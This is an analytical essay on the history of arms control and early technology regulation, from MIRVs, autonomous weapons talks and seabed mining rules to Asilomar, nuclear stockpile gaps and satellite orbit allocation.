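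Kieninger calls this a mistake, because Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up. But Kieninger accepts that nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have agreed to stop in 1969, when only the United States had tested the technology.

Potter called it a "myth" that the time for a verifiable ban had passed, and argued that a ban on land-based MIRVs was still practical. Later agreements partly supported this. The 1979 SALT II treaty, which never entered into force, counted every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as carrying them, and the 1991 START treaty allowed inspectors to check the number of warheads on selected missiles. A ban was still possible after 1970, but it would have required more cooperation, and both sides would have had to dismantle weapons.

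The United States and Russia signed START II in January 1993 to remove MIRVs from land-based missiles. Russia's parliament approved it in 2000 on condition that the United States stayed in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia announced the next day that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never entered into force. The United States removed its land-based MIRVs anyway. In 2020, Defense Daily reported that the United States had MIRVs only on submarines, while Russia and China still had them on land-based missiles.

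### When inspections are dangerous

Verification problems seem to explain much of this history, but a government can usually prove that it is not building a weapon by letting inspectors look. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments so often refuse because inspectors may learn things that make the country easier to attack.

In the model, one state might secretly arm while another watches for signs of it. For a deal to work, the watching state must be likely enough to detect cheating, but what it learns must not make it better off breaking the deal by attacking or building up its own forces.

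The detection requirement can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *d* the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the total value of the deal to both sides, compared with having no deal. *G* is what the cheater gains by becoming armed instead of being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. If we ignore the discount for later payoffs, a deal is possible when

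[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*.

The left side is the chance that the other state finds out, multiplied by the most it could offer as a reward for compliance. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 30, *k* is 1 and *p* is 0.2. The expected gain is 5, so the other state needs at least a 37.5 percent chance of detecting an attempt. If the cheater can work faster and *p* rises to 0.3, the required chance rises to about 71 percent.

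If spies and satellites provide enough information to catch cheating, states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise they need inspectors, and no deal is possible if inspections good enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much about the country's defences. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. The Soviet Union faced the same problem in 1946.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies. They limited battleships in 1922 and 1930 without inspections, because battleships took years to build and shipyards could not hide them. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so France wanted inspections, but Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had.

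Secrecy did much more harm to Iraq. It had ended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces. The security office that hid the programmes also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

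Better inspection methods can sometimes solve the problem. During talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, American negotiators demanded access to any missile site at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. They later devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles that both sides had already deployed.

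### Telling weapons from civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe explain why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. They ask how easily observers can tell a military use from a civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. States need closer inspections when the uses look alike, and those inspections will reveal more secrets if the technology is widely used.

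| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Satellites in the 1960s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and laser weapons: states rely on their own intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel: intrusive inspections are acceptable | Modern biotechnology, drones and later spacecraft: agreement is very difficult |

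Applying this scheme to 24 technologies gave 29 cases, because some technologies changed category over time. Of the five cases in the most difficult group, only biotechnology had produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated on a huge scale.

Space technology moved from the easiest group to the hardest within about ten years. In the 1960s, American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces used satellites for navigation, surveillance and targeting. The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

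Long-range missiles became easier to control over the same period. In 1964, the United States proposed to freeze missile numbers. It also demanded inspections, because Soviet military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites as space rockets. By the early 1970s, most military missiles were in underground silos and looked quite different from space launchers. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and both sides accepted limits in SALT I.

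The sources disagree about why SALT I succeeded where the 1964 freeze had failed. Coe and Vaynman emphasise better satellite surveillance, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasise the change in the missiles themselves. Kieninger points out that the Soviet Union was far behind in 1964, so a freeze would have preserved the American lead. All three changes happened at about the same time, so this case can't show which mattered most.

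The scheme also has trouble separating the risks of verification from military value. A technology that armed forces use in many ways is risky to inspect, but they would also hate to lose it. If governments refuse to limit it, either reason could explain the refusal.

### Were the bans early or just cheap?

| Weapon or use | How close it was | What armed forces gave up | How states could check |
|---|---|---|---|
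| Bases in Antarctica | Feasible but costly | Very little | Inspections at any time |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Feasible within a few years | A worse alternative to missiles | Own intelligence |
| Biological weapons | Already developed, rarely used | A weapon the United States did not need but the Soviet Union wanted | No reliable method |
| Blinding lasers | Prototypes and one on sale | One narrow use of lasers | Injuries on the battlefield |
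| MIRVs (no ban) | In testing from 1968 | A cheap way to multiply warheads | Flight tests, but only early on |

Acting early is not enough. In 1899, governments at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. When they met again in 1907, air power looked more useful, and Germany, France and Russia declined to renew the ban. Italy dropped bombs from aeroplanes in Libya four years later. The American military likewise wanted MIRVs before the first test flight, because it could already see what they would do.

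States have also banned weapons that armies already had. The INF Treaty eliminated deployed missiles, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 required states to destroy large stockpiles at considerable expense. Acting early is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a ban, though it can make one much cheaper.

Low military value fits the four successful bans better. In each case, the leading powers had an alternative they preferred or no strong use for the weapon. But analysts often judge a weapon's value after governments have given it up, which makes the explanation hard to disprove. Governments can also value the same weapon differently. The Soviet Union thought biological weapons were worth a vast secret programme while the United States was abandoning its own.

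Ease of verification does more to explain which bans held than which bans governments signed. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention without any reliable way to check compliance, and the Soviet biological weapons programme remained largely hidden for more than fifteen years. Inspections in Antarctica and intelligence on early satellites, by contrast, made cheating risky.

The United States and the Soviet Union discussed missile defences and multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) in the same talks, so timing alone does not explain why they limited the defences but not MIRVs. The 1972 ABM Treaty allowed each side two missile defence sites, although the United States had planned twelve. MIRVs remained unlimited. Limits on defences were easier to verify because the defences needed large radars that satellites could see, and many experts doubted that the defences would work. The United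 States also expected to keep its lead in MIRVs, which gave it less reason to limit them.

Domestic politics may also matter. In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can lead rivals to take a chance on an agreement. The INF Treaty followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in the Soviet Union. However, a change of leader does not explain why governments banned blinding lasers but not other lasers.

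The early bans therefore seem to have succeeded mainly because governments gave up little. Acting early helped keep the sacrifice small when armed forces had not yet bought the weapon, trained people to use it and planned wars around it, but it did not help when the weapon's advantages were obvious from the start. This seems the most plausible explanation, but there are few cases to judge from, and some of these bans might have failed if governments had waited another decade.

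### Autonomous weapons, 2013–2026

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2013, a United Nations human rights expert, Christof Heyns, asked states to suspend work on them until they had agreed on rules. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) first met on the subject in May 2014 and set up a formal expert group that began work in 2017. For decades, warships had carried guns that could automatically shoot down incoming missiles, but weapons that could search for human targets were mostly still in development.

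The expert group agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. Russia and the United States already opposed a treaty, and a review conference in 2021 did not agree to negotiate one.

The war in Ukraine then made autonomy much more valuable. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can complete an attack on its own has a clear advantage. Ukraine and Poland were among the states that abstained in 2024 when the General Assembly voted for further talks on autonomous weapons. We would expect this if states facing Russian forces were becoming reluctant to limit a weapon they might need.

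Battlefield use explains the main opponents' positions less well, because Russia and the United States had objected before 2022. The United States voted for General Assembly resolutions on the subject in 2023 and 2024 but against one in 2025. A new American administration had taken office between the last two votes, which is a simpler explanation for the change than events in the war.

Campaigners drew the opposite lesson from the fighting. Nicole van Rooijen, who leads the coalition Stop Killer Robots, said that armies were already deploying the technology and that further delay put civilians at risk. The coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted the supporters halfway through the November 2026 CCW review conference. Jurist describes the same 98 states more cautiously, as either supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one.

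Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty and wanted to finish it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). A clear majority supported a slower plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

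The United States preferred voluntary rules. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing laws of war covered autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty replied that governments had not written those laws for machines that choose their own targets.

The proposal weakened over the final night, as Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Supporters first gave up a firm commitment to a protocol and offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. By about two in the morning, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

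The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

The consensus rule made it easy to block a treaty, but the same rule applied in 1995, when the CCW banned blinding lasers. The major military powers could accept that ban because it did not restrict the lasers they found useful. A broad treaty on autonomous weapons would limit weapons that armies already use in combat and expect to use more.

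Such a ban would also be very hard to verify. Software may be the only difference between a drone that needs a pilot's approval to attack and one that does not, and an army could change the software after an inspection. The damage from an attack would not usually reveal whether a person or the software had chosen the target. Vaynman and Volpe expect similar problems with most military uses of AI, and suggest that states regulate behaviour whose effects others can observe instead of trying to limit the technology. States would then be responding to violations after the harm had occurred. Some promises about behaviour are also hard to check, such as the 2024 understanding between the United States and China that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

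Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to negotiate outside the CCW. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines, banning them in a separate 1997 treaty without the United States, Russia or China. Most countries joined, and many destroyed their stocks. But in 2025, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they thought they might need landmines against a Russian invasion.

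## What happens when rules are written before the technology arrives?

Most of the preventive bans required armed forces to give up very little. Early rules for a new industry are harder to agree on, because negotiators must divide profits before anyone knows how large they will be or who will earn them. The most ambitious attempt at such rules is Part XI of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a 1982 treaty that also covers navigation, fishing and coastal waters.

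### A mining law without any mines

Potato-sized nodules containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on parts of the deep Pacific floor. In 1965, the American engineer John Mero predicted that companies would soon mine them at a profit. Two years later, Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, warned that technologically advanced countries would divide the seabed among themselves, and proposed that it should belong to everyone. The General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national limits the "common heritage of mankind" in 1970, and a conference to write the rules opened in 1973.

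In 1978, an international consortium lifted several hundred tonnes of nodules from the seabed, about five kilometres down. Negotiators had good reason at the time to expect a mining industry before long, so they wrote detailed rules for it.

Part XI created the International Seabed Authority to license mining. It also created the Enterprise, an international mining company through which developing countries could take part. Member states would provide interest-free loans for half the cost of the Enterprise's first mine and guarantee loans for the rest. A company applying for a licence had to offer two sites of similar value, and the Authority would reserve one for the Enterprise or developing countries. If the Enterprise could not buy mining technology on the open market, licensed companies had to sell it theirs at a fair price.

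Countries that exported the same metals from mines on land, such as Canada, Zaire and Zambia, wanted a limit on seabed production. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) contains the formula for this ceiling, which equalled five years' growth in world nickel consumption before mining began, plus 60 percent of the growth after that. The Enterprise had priority for 38,000 tonnes a year, and no project could produce more than 46,500.

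Suppose the world uses 700,000 tonnes of nickel a year at the start of the calculation, and consumption grows by 3.7 percent a year, as it did from 1965 to 1979. In the first year of mining, the ceiling would be about 158,000 tonnes. The Enterprise's share would leave 120,000 tonnes, enough for two full-sized projects and part of a third. At 1.6 percent growth, the trend from 1972 to 1986, the ceiling would be about 70,000 tonnes. The 32,000 tonnes left after the Enterprise's share would not be enough for one full-sized project.

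### Why industrial states stayed out

The conference adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. President Reagan objected to the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology and the cost of the Enterprise. He also disliked the voting rules, under which three-quarters of the members could eventually change the mining system for everyone.

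These objections would have applied even if mining had arrived on time, as forecast, and American companies would then have had even more to lose. Young's veil of uncertainty was thin here because everyone could see which countries had mining companies and which would compete with them by mining on land.

Rabitz expects early agreements to be shallow, but Part XI was a deep agreement on paper. Several of the states best able to mine, however, refused to join it. The United States had already passed a law in 1980 to license its own companies until an international system existed, and West Germany, Britain, France and Japan passed similar laws.

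The seabed mining industry then failed to develop, which the UN documents in the International Seabed Authority's *Secretary-General's Informal Consultations on Outstanding Issues Relating to the Deep Seabed Mining* (2002) attribute to a long slump in metal markets, among other changes. At the late-1970s rate of nickel growth, the formula would have allowed eight to ten projects by 2000, but by the early 1990s the UN expected it to allow only about two. Companies also owed the Authority $1 million a year from the day it approved their contracts, although they might not sell any metal for decades. In July 1990, the UN secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, said that commercial mining had "receded into the next century".

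### The 1994 rewrite

By 1990, the convention had nearly enough ratifications to enter into force, but few came from industrial states. Pérez de Cuéllar invited about 30 governments to informal talks, and up to 90 delegations later took part. The UN kept no official records, so delegates could try out ideas without committing their governments. In August 1993, diplomats from eleven countries, including the United States, Nigeria and Indonesia, circulated an anonymous draft that became the basis for a new agreement.

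| Subject | Part XI in 1982 | Agreement of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Ceiling tied to nickel consumption | No ceiling, but ordinary trade rules and limits on subsidies |
| Technology | Compulsory sale if the open market fails | Purchase on commercial terms or through joint ventures |
| The Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | No duty to finance it, and joint ventures to begin with |
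| Council votes | Large majorities or consensus | Groups such as major investors and consumers can also block decisions |
| Changes to the system | Three-quarters of members can bind the rest after a review | No special review conference, and ordinary amendment rules |

The General Assembly adopted the agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The agreement overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict, and any state that now ratifies the convention also accepts the agreement. States that had already ratified the convention could sign the agreement under a simplified procedure, which bound them after a year unless they objected. Germany, France, Japan and Britain joined within three years.

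Developing countries gave up most of what they had won in 1982, partly because it was no longer worth much. Private investment in seabed mining had almost stopped, and their negotiators increasingly accepted that large revenues were far off. The end of the Cold War had also made market rules more widely acceptable. Waiting therefore helped governments to agree, mainly because it lowered the revenue they expected from mining.

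The 1994 agreement did not bring in the United States, which signed it but never ratified the convention. The agreement offers the United States a council seat if it joins. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), when members filled council seats in July 2026, Italy took one on the understanding that it would give the seat to the United States if the United States joined.

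### The unfinished mining code

The negotiators of the early 1990s tried not to repeat the mistake of regulating too early. They decided that new production rules were neither necessary nor prudent until mining was closer, and settled for general principles. Under the 1994 agreement, a member state whose company plans to apply for a mining contract can ask the Authority's council to complete the rules within two years. If the council misses the deadline, it must still consider the company's application.

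Nauru, a small Pacific island state, made such a request in June 2021, and the deadline passed in July 2023 without a code. Bottollier-Depois (2025) reported in *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure* that the council had finished a line-by-line reading of the 107 draft regulations but was still far from agreement. In July 2026, the council was working on a third version of the consolidated text.

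Many of the remaining disputes are about money, as they were in 1982. Governments have not settled how to share the proceeds or how to compensate countries that mine the same metals on land. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, one delegate worried that mining might earn the Authority too "little money" to share. Many companies with exploration contracts have spent less than they planned, which they attribute to the lack of rules for mining itself.

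Early negotiators misjudged both when seabed mining would start and how large an issue the environment would become. According to the International Seabed Authority, a 1992 summary of the UN talks described the environment as the only one of the nine subjects under discussion that was not controversial. By July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause on mining because scientists still know little about life on the deep seabed.

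### The United States goes its own way

On 24 April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for seabed mining, including in international waters. The order relies on the 1980 law, which Congress intended as a temporary measure. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) notes that the company wants to mine many of the same areas that two of its other subsidiaries hold under exploration contracts with the Authority. Those areas came from sites reserved for developing countries, and Nauru and Tonga sponsor the contracts.

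In July 2025, the Authority opened an inquiry into whether the two subsidiaries were meeting their obligations. The subsidiaries challenged the inquiry before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, arguing that the process was unfair. In July 2026, the tribunal's seabed chamber told the Authority to clarify its procedure and told both sides not to make the dispute worse.

American officials have since certified the company's exploration application, a preliminary step towards a licence. Conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), a press release by the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs. The company expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, Marine Technology News reported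 in *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). By October, the areas companies were claiming under American law rivalled the Authority's licensed areas in size, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026).

The administration is also opening the seabed in American waters, which are outside the Authority's jurisdiction. Tomassoni (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* that one company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres. *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that a federal court then halted the government's Pacific mining plans because regulators had not assessed the risks to endangered marine life.

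The United States has long argued that mining the international seabed is a freedom of the high seas that it never gave up by treaty. Many members of the Authority reply that mining outside its control is illegal. In July 2026, they considered asking the tribunal for an opinion but could not agree to.

A finished mining code would not have bound the United States, but it might have given The Metals Company less reason to look for another regulator, since the company complained that the Authority had failed to adopt the rules on time. The history of seabed mining is therefore evidence against writing detailed rules decades too early, and against assuming that governments will finish them quickly once the industry is ready.

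### The Moon Agreement

The Outer Space Treaty prohibits states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit or claiming territory on the Moon, but it does not specifically address mining. The 1979 Moon Agreement was meant to fill this gap. It declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, and its parties promised to set up an international system for mining when mining was "about to become feasible", and to share the benefits fairly.

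Unlike Part XI, the Moon Agreement had no production formula and no international company, so a bad forecast could make little of it obsolete. It still failed to attract the main space powers. The law of the sea talks were under way at the same time, and American critics expected the agreement's future system to resemble Part XI. The L5 Society, a group that wanted to build settlements in space, lobbied against ratification, and the Senate never approved the treaty.

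The agreement entered into force in 1984 after five ratifications. Russia, China and the United States never joined, and India and France signed without ratifying. Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, which reduced the membership to 17.

National laws have filled much of the gap in international rules. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. In 2020, the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon. The signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. More than 50 countries have now signed, including Australia and the Netherlands, which also belong to the Moon Agreement.

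Nobody has mined the Moon commercially, so governments could still agree on how to share the proceeds. A UN working group is drafting principles on space resources. But it has to start from a position many states have already endorsed, that companies can own what they dig up and don't have to share the profits.

### Bombs from balloons

The 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons was limited to five years because governments were uncertain how the technology would develop. Russia had proposed a permanent ban, but the American delegate, Captain William Crozier, argued for a temporary one. He said that balloons were then too inaccurate to be useful, but later aircraft might be precise enough to shorten battles and spare lives, so governments should not permanently give up a weapon they knew so little about.

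The ban covered balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature", so it would have applied to aeroplanes, which did not yet exist. It bound its parties only in wars among themselves and lapsed if a country outside the agreement joined the fighting. Britain, the leading naval power, did not sign.

The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, and the ban ran out less than two years later. The 1907 conference adopted a replacement that would last until the end of a third peace conference, which the First World War prevented. Britain and the United States accepted the replacement, but Germany, France and Russia did not, so it was useless in a general European war.

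The five-year limit kept governments from being bound for long by a rule they did not understand, but it also let them drop the rule easily just as it began to matter. The forecast behind the limit was roughly right, since Crozier expected aircraft to improve.

### Asilomar

The best case for early rules in this period comes from biology. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. The American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus into bacteria that can live in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might spread cancer. Berg postponed the work.

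In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks better. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed not to carry out the most dangerous experiments for the time being.

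The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Researchers then tested some of the fears. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus. Other specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. The NIH substantially relaxed its guidelines from 1979 and again in the following years.

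The guidelines bound only institutions that received federal money, and other countries wrote their own. Because the guidelines were not a treaty, a single agency could revise them without asking more than a hundred governments to ratify the change.

The participants also had narrower interests. Most wanted to continue the same kind of research, and they did not have to divide mining revenue or protect a country's exports. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. Critics argued that scientists were regulating themselves to keep politicians out, and that the public had little say in which risks were acceptable.

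Asilomar's rules were easy to relax partly because the scientists they restricted wanted them relaxed and had the expertise to gather the evidence. If the experiments had shown that the work was more dangerous than expected, the NIH would have had to impose stricter rules on laboratories that had already invested in it. The history of recombinant DNA doesn't show whether scientists would have accepted stricter rules as readily as they accepted looser ones.

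### Which failures would waiting have cured?

Waiting would have corrected the forecast about seabed mining. By 1990, negotiators knew that the nickel formula was too strict and that the Enterprise would have nothing to do for years. Governments would have lost very little by postponing those details in 1982. Waiting would have been less informative for recombinant DNA, because researchers learned about the risks from carefully controlled experiments.

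Governments have had since 1982 to decide how to share the proceeds of seabed mining, and they are still arguing about it. They agreed most easily in 1994, when there was little to share. Delay in agreeing rules for the Moon has given states time to pass laws that favour their own companies. A similar problem arises when countries claim satellite orbits on a first-come basis.

Terms that are too hard to revise are mainly a drafting problem, which negotiators can avoid whenever they write a treaty. Part XI did provide for a review, but only 15 years after commercial production began. Production never began, so governments could have waited indefinitely for the review that was meant to correct their forecast. Setting a fixed date would have avoided this, and treaties can be made flexible in other ways. But flexibility does not settle who should gain, and the balloon ban lapsed because governments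 found it easy to abandon.

Leaving seabed mining out of the 1982 convention may not have been wise. The industrial states might have joined sooner, but many developing countries had accepted rules on navigation partly in return for the mining rules in Part XI, so without Part XI there might have been no convention. The United States and several allies were also preparing to license mining under their own laws. If metal prices had risen in the 1980s instead of falling, companies might have begun mining before governments agreed on common rules.

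## Does delay widen the gap between leading and lagging states?

Many developing countries wanted seabed rules in place before mining began, because they expected to have less influence once foreign companies owned the machines. People make the same argument about most new technologies. If governments wait, the leading states will move further ahead, and the others will have to accept whatever terms they are offered. This sometimes happens, depending on the technology and how one measures the gap.

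### Four measures of a gap

Suppose one state has 100 units of some capability and a rival has 50. The absolute gap is 50 units, and the ratio is 2 to 1. The leader's head start is the time since it had 50 units. A fourth measure is the number of states that have the technology at all.

These measures can give different results even in a simple case. If a leader's capability doubles every year and a rival follows the same path seven months later, the head start stays at seven months and the ratio at about 1.5 to 1, but the absolute gap doubles every year.

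### American and Soviet warheads

The nuclear arms race is a useful test because researchers have estimated both superpowers' arsenals for every year. The warhead totals below are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, reproduced in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

| | 1949 | 1955 | 1962 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American warheads | 235 | 3,057 | 27,387 | 24,826 |
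| Soviet warheads | 1 | 200 | 3,322 | 25,393 |
| American lead in warheads | 234 | 2,857 | 24,065 | −567 |
| American warheads per Soviet warhead | 235 | 15 | 8 | 0.98 |
| Years since the United States had the Soviet total | 4 | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| States with warheads | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Between 1949 and 1962, the United States' lead over the Soviet Union in nuclear warheads grew about a hundredfold, while the ratio of US to Soviet warheads fell from 235 to 8. Each side could therefore have cited a measure showing that it was losing ground. The absolute gap peaked at nearly 26,000 warheads in 1965 and had closed by 1978.

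The American head start, measured in years, grew to 17 just as the Soviet Union drew level, because the American total had stopped rising in the mid-1960s, so a lead measured in time is informative only while the leader keeps advancing.

Official American figures are somewhat lower. The US Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* gives 170 warheads for 1949 and 2,422 for 1955, and the department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives 25,540 for 1962 and 24,418 for 1978. With these figures, the ratios are 170, 12, 7.7 and 0.96, but the pattern is the same. The Soviet figures are less certain because Russia has released very little information about its stockpile.

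Warheads also differ greatly in destructive power (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles*, 2026). Between 1960 and 1961, the American stockpile grew from 18,638 to 22,229 warheads, but its total explosive power fell by almost half. By 1962, the Soviet Union had an eighth as many warheads as the United States but could kill millions of Americans, so the gap in deterrence had closed well before the gap in warhead numbers.

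The number of nuclear-armed states rose slowly. The 1978 count includes Israel, which had 20 warheads in 1975 according to Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*. It excludes India, which had tested a device but not built an arsenal. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, but *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimated that the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) had built about 97 percent of the 125,000 warheads produced since 1945.

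Delay mainly helped the Soviet Union. A freeze in 1955 or 1962 would have left it far behind the United States, but by the late 1970s it could negotiate as an equal. China also gained, because it tested a bomb before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date. Most other states were no closer to the superpowers than before.

### Why leaders pull ahead and others catch up

Production experience can widen a gap. In 1936, the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 percent each time total output doubled. If costs fall at that rate, a leader that has built 1,000 units can make the next one for about 23 percent of what it costs a rival that has built 10. If each then builds another 1,000, the figure rises to about 80 percent. Experience therefore protects a leader best when its rivals cannot produce much, for example because they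 lack customers or equipment.

Large producers can also spread the cost of research and factories over more sales. Leaders sometimes set technical standards that others have to follow or pay for, as the Marconi Company tried to do with radio. Where the law gives a patent, a mining site or a radio frequency to whoever claims it first, a short technical lead can become a lasting legal advantage.

Other forces narrow the gap. A lagging state knows that the technology works and which approach succeeded, so it can skip many failed experiments. It can also hire people, buy equipment, read published research or steal secrets. The first Soviet atomic bomb closely copied an American design that spies had supplied. Costs also fall, so countries such as Kenya and Rwanda could afford small satellites by the late 2010s.

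Followers tend to catch up faster when they mainly lack knowledge than when they mainly lack a rare material or a huge factory. They cannot copy legal priority, so they can gain it only if the holder sells it or gives it up, or if the rules change.

### Satellite orbits and radio frequencies

A satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it seems to stand still in the sky and a fixed dish on the ground can point at it. Satellites in this geostationary orbit that use the same frequencies must be spaced apart to keep their signals from interfering. At a spacing of two degrees, the orbit has room for 180 such satellites, and only some of those positions are well placed to serve any one continent.

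The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) manages claims to these positions. A government files its plans for a satellite network and then negotiates with governments whose earlier filings it might affect. Once the ITU has recorded the network in its register, later networks must avoid interfering with it. When a satellite wears out, its operator can usually replace it in the same position and keep its priority.

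Countries without satellites objected that the best orbital positions would be gone before they could afford to use them. In 1973, ITU members agreed in their governing treaty that frequencies and the geostationary orbit were limited natural resources to which countries should have equitable access, but the treaty did not reserve positions for any country.

On 3 December 1976, a group of equatorial states including Colombia, Ecuador, Kenya and Indonesia claimed in the Bogotá Declaration that each owned the stretch of geostationary orbit above its territory. They argued that the orbit exists because of the Earth's gravity and is therefore not part of outer space. Other states would need permission to place satellites there. Most governments rejected this because the Outer Space Treaty forbids national claims in space, and the equatorial states had no means of enforcing theirs. Indonesia had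 already narrowed its gap with the leading states by buying a satellite, which an American company built and NASA launched that July.

The declaration failed as law but added to the pressure for reserved places. In 1977, the ITU had already divided positions and channels for television satellites among the countries of Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania. At a conference held in two sessions, in 1985 and 1988, its members agreed on a similar plan for communications satellites. Every member received at least one geostationary position and a set of frequencies for serving its own territory, whether or not it was ready to launch a satellite.

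The industrial states could accept the plan partly because it covered frequencies that operators were not yet using heavily, while the busiest frequencies stayed open to whoever filed first. The plan did not fund satellites, and many governments never launched one to use their reserved place. In 2019, ITU members had to give priority to new filings by countries whose older television allotments had suffered badly from interference by later networks. A reserved place therefore protects a latecomer's legal right, but the place may lose value while it is unused.

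First-come rules do not always favour the most capable state, because they can reward early filing as well as early technical development. Around 1990, Tonga, which had no space programme, filed for 16 geostationary positions, hoping to rent them to foreign companies. Established operators protested, and Tonga settled for six.

The contest has moved to low orbits, where thousands of satellites provide internet access. By the end of 2025, SpaceX operated more than 9,000 Starlink satellites, well over half of all working satellites. Two large Chinese constellations had fewer than 200 each. Filing costs much less than launching, so governments have filed for far more satellites than anyone has built. Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 in 2021, and China filed for nearly 200,000 in December 2025.

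The ITU has tried to stop speculative filings from blocking others. An operator must put its first satellite into use within seven years of filing. Under a rule agreed in 2019, it must launch a tenth of a large constellation within nine years, half within twelve and all of it within fourteen, or the ITU reduces its recorded claim. These deadlines remove unused claims but also favour states with cheap, frequent launches.

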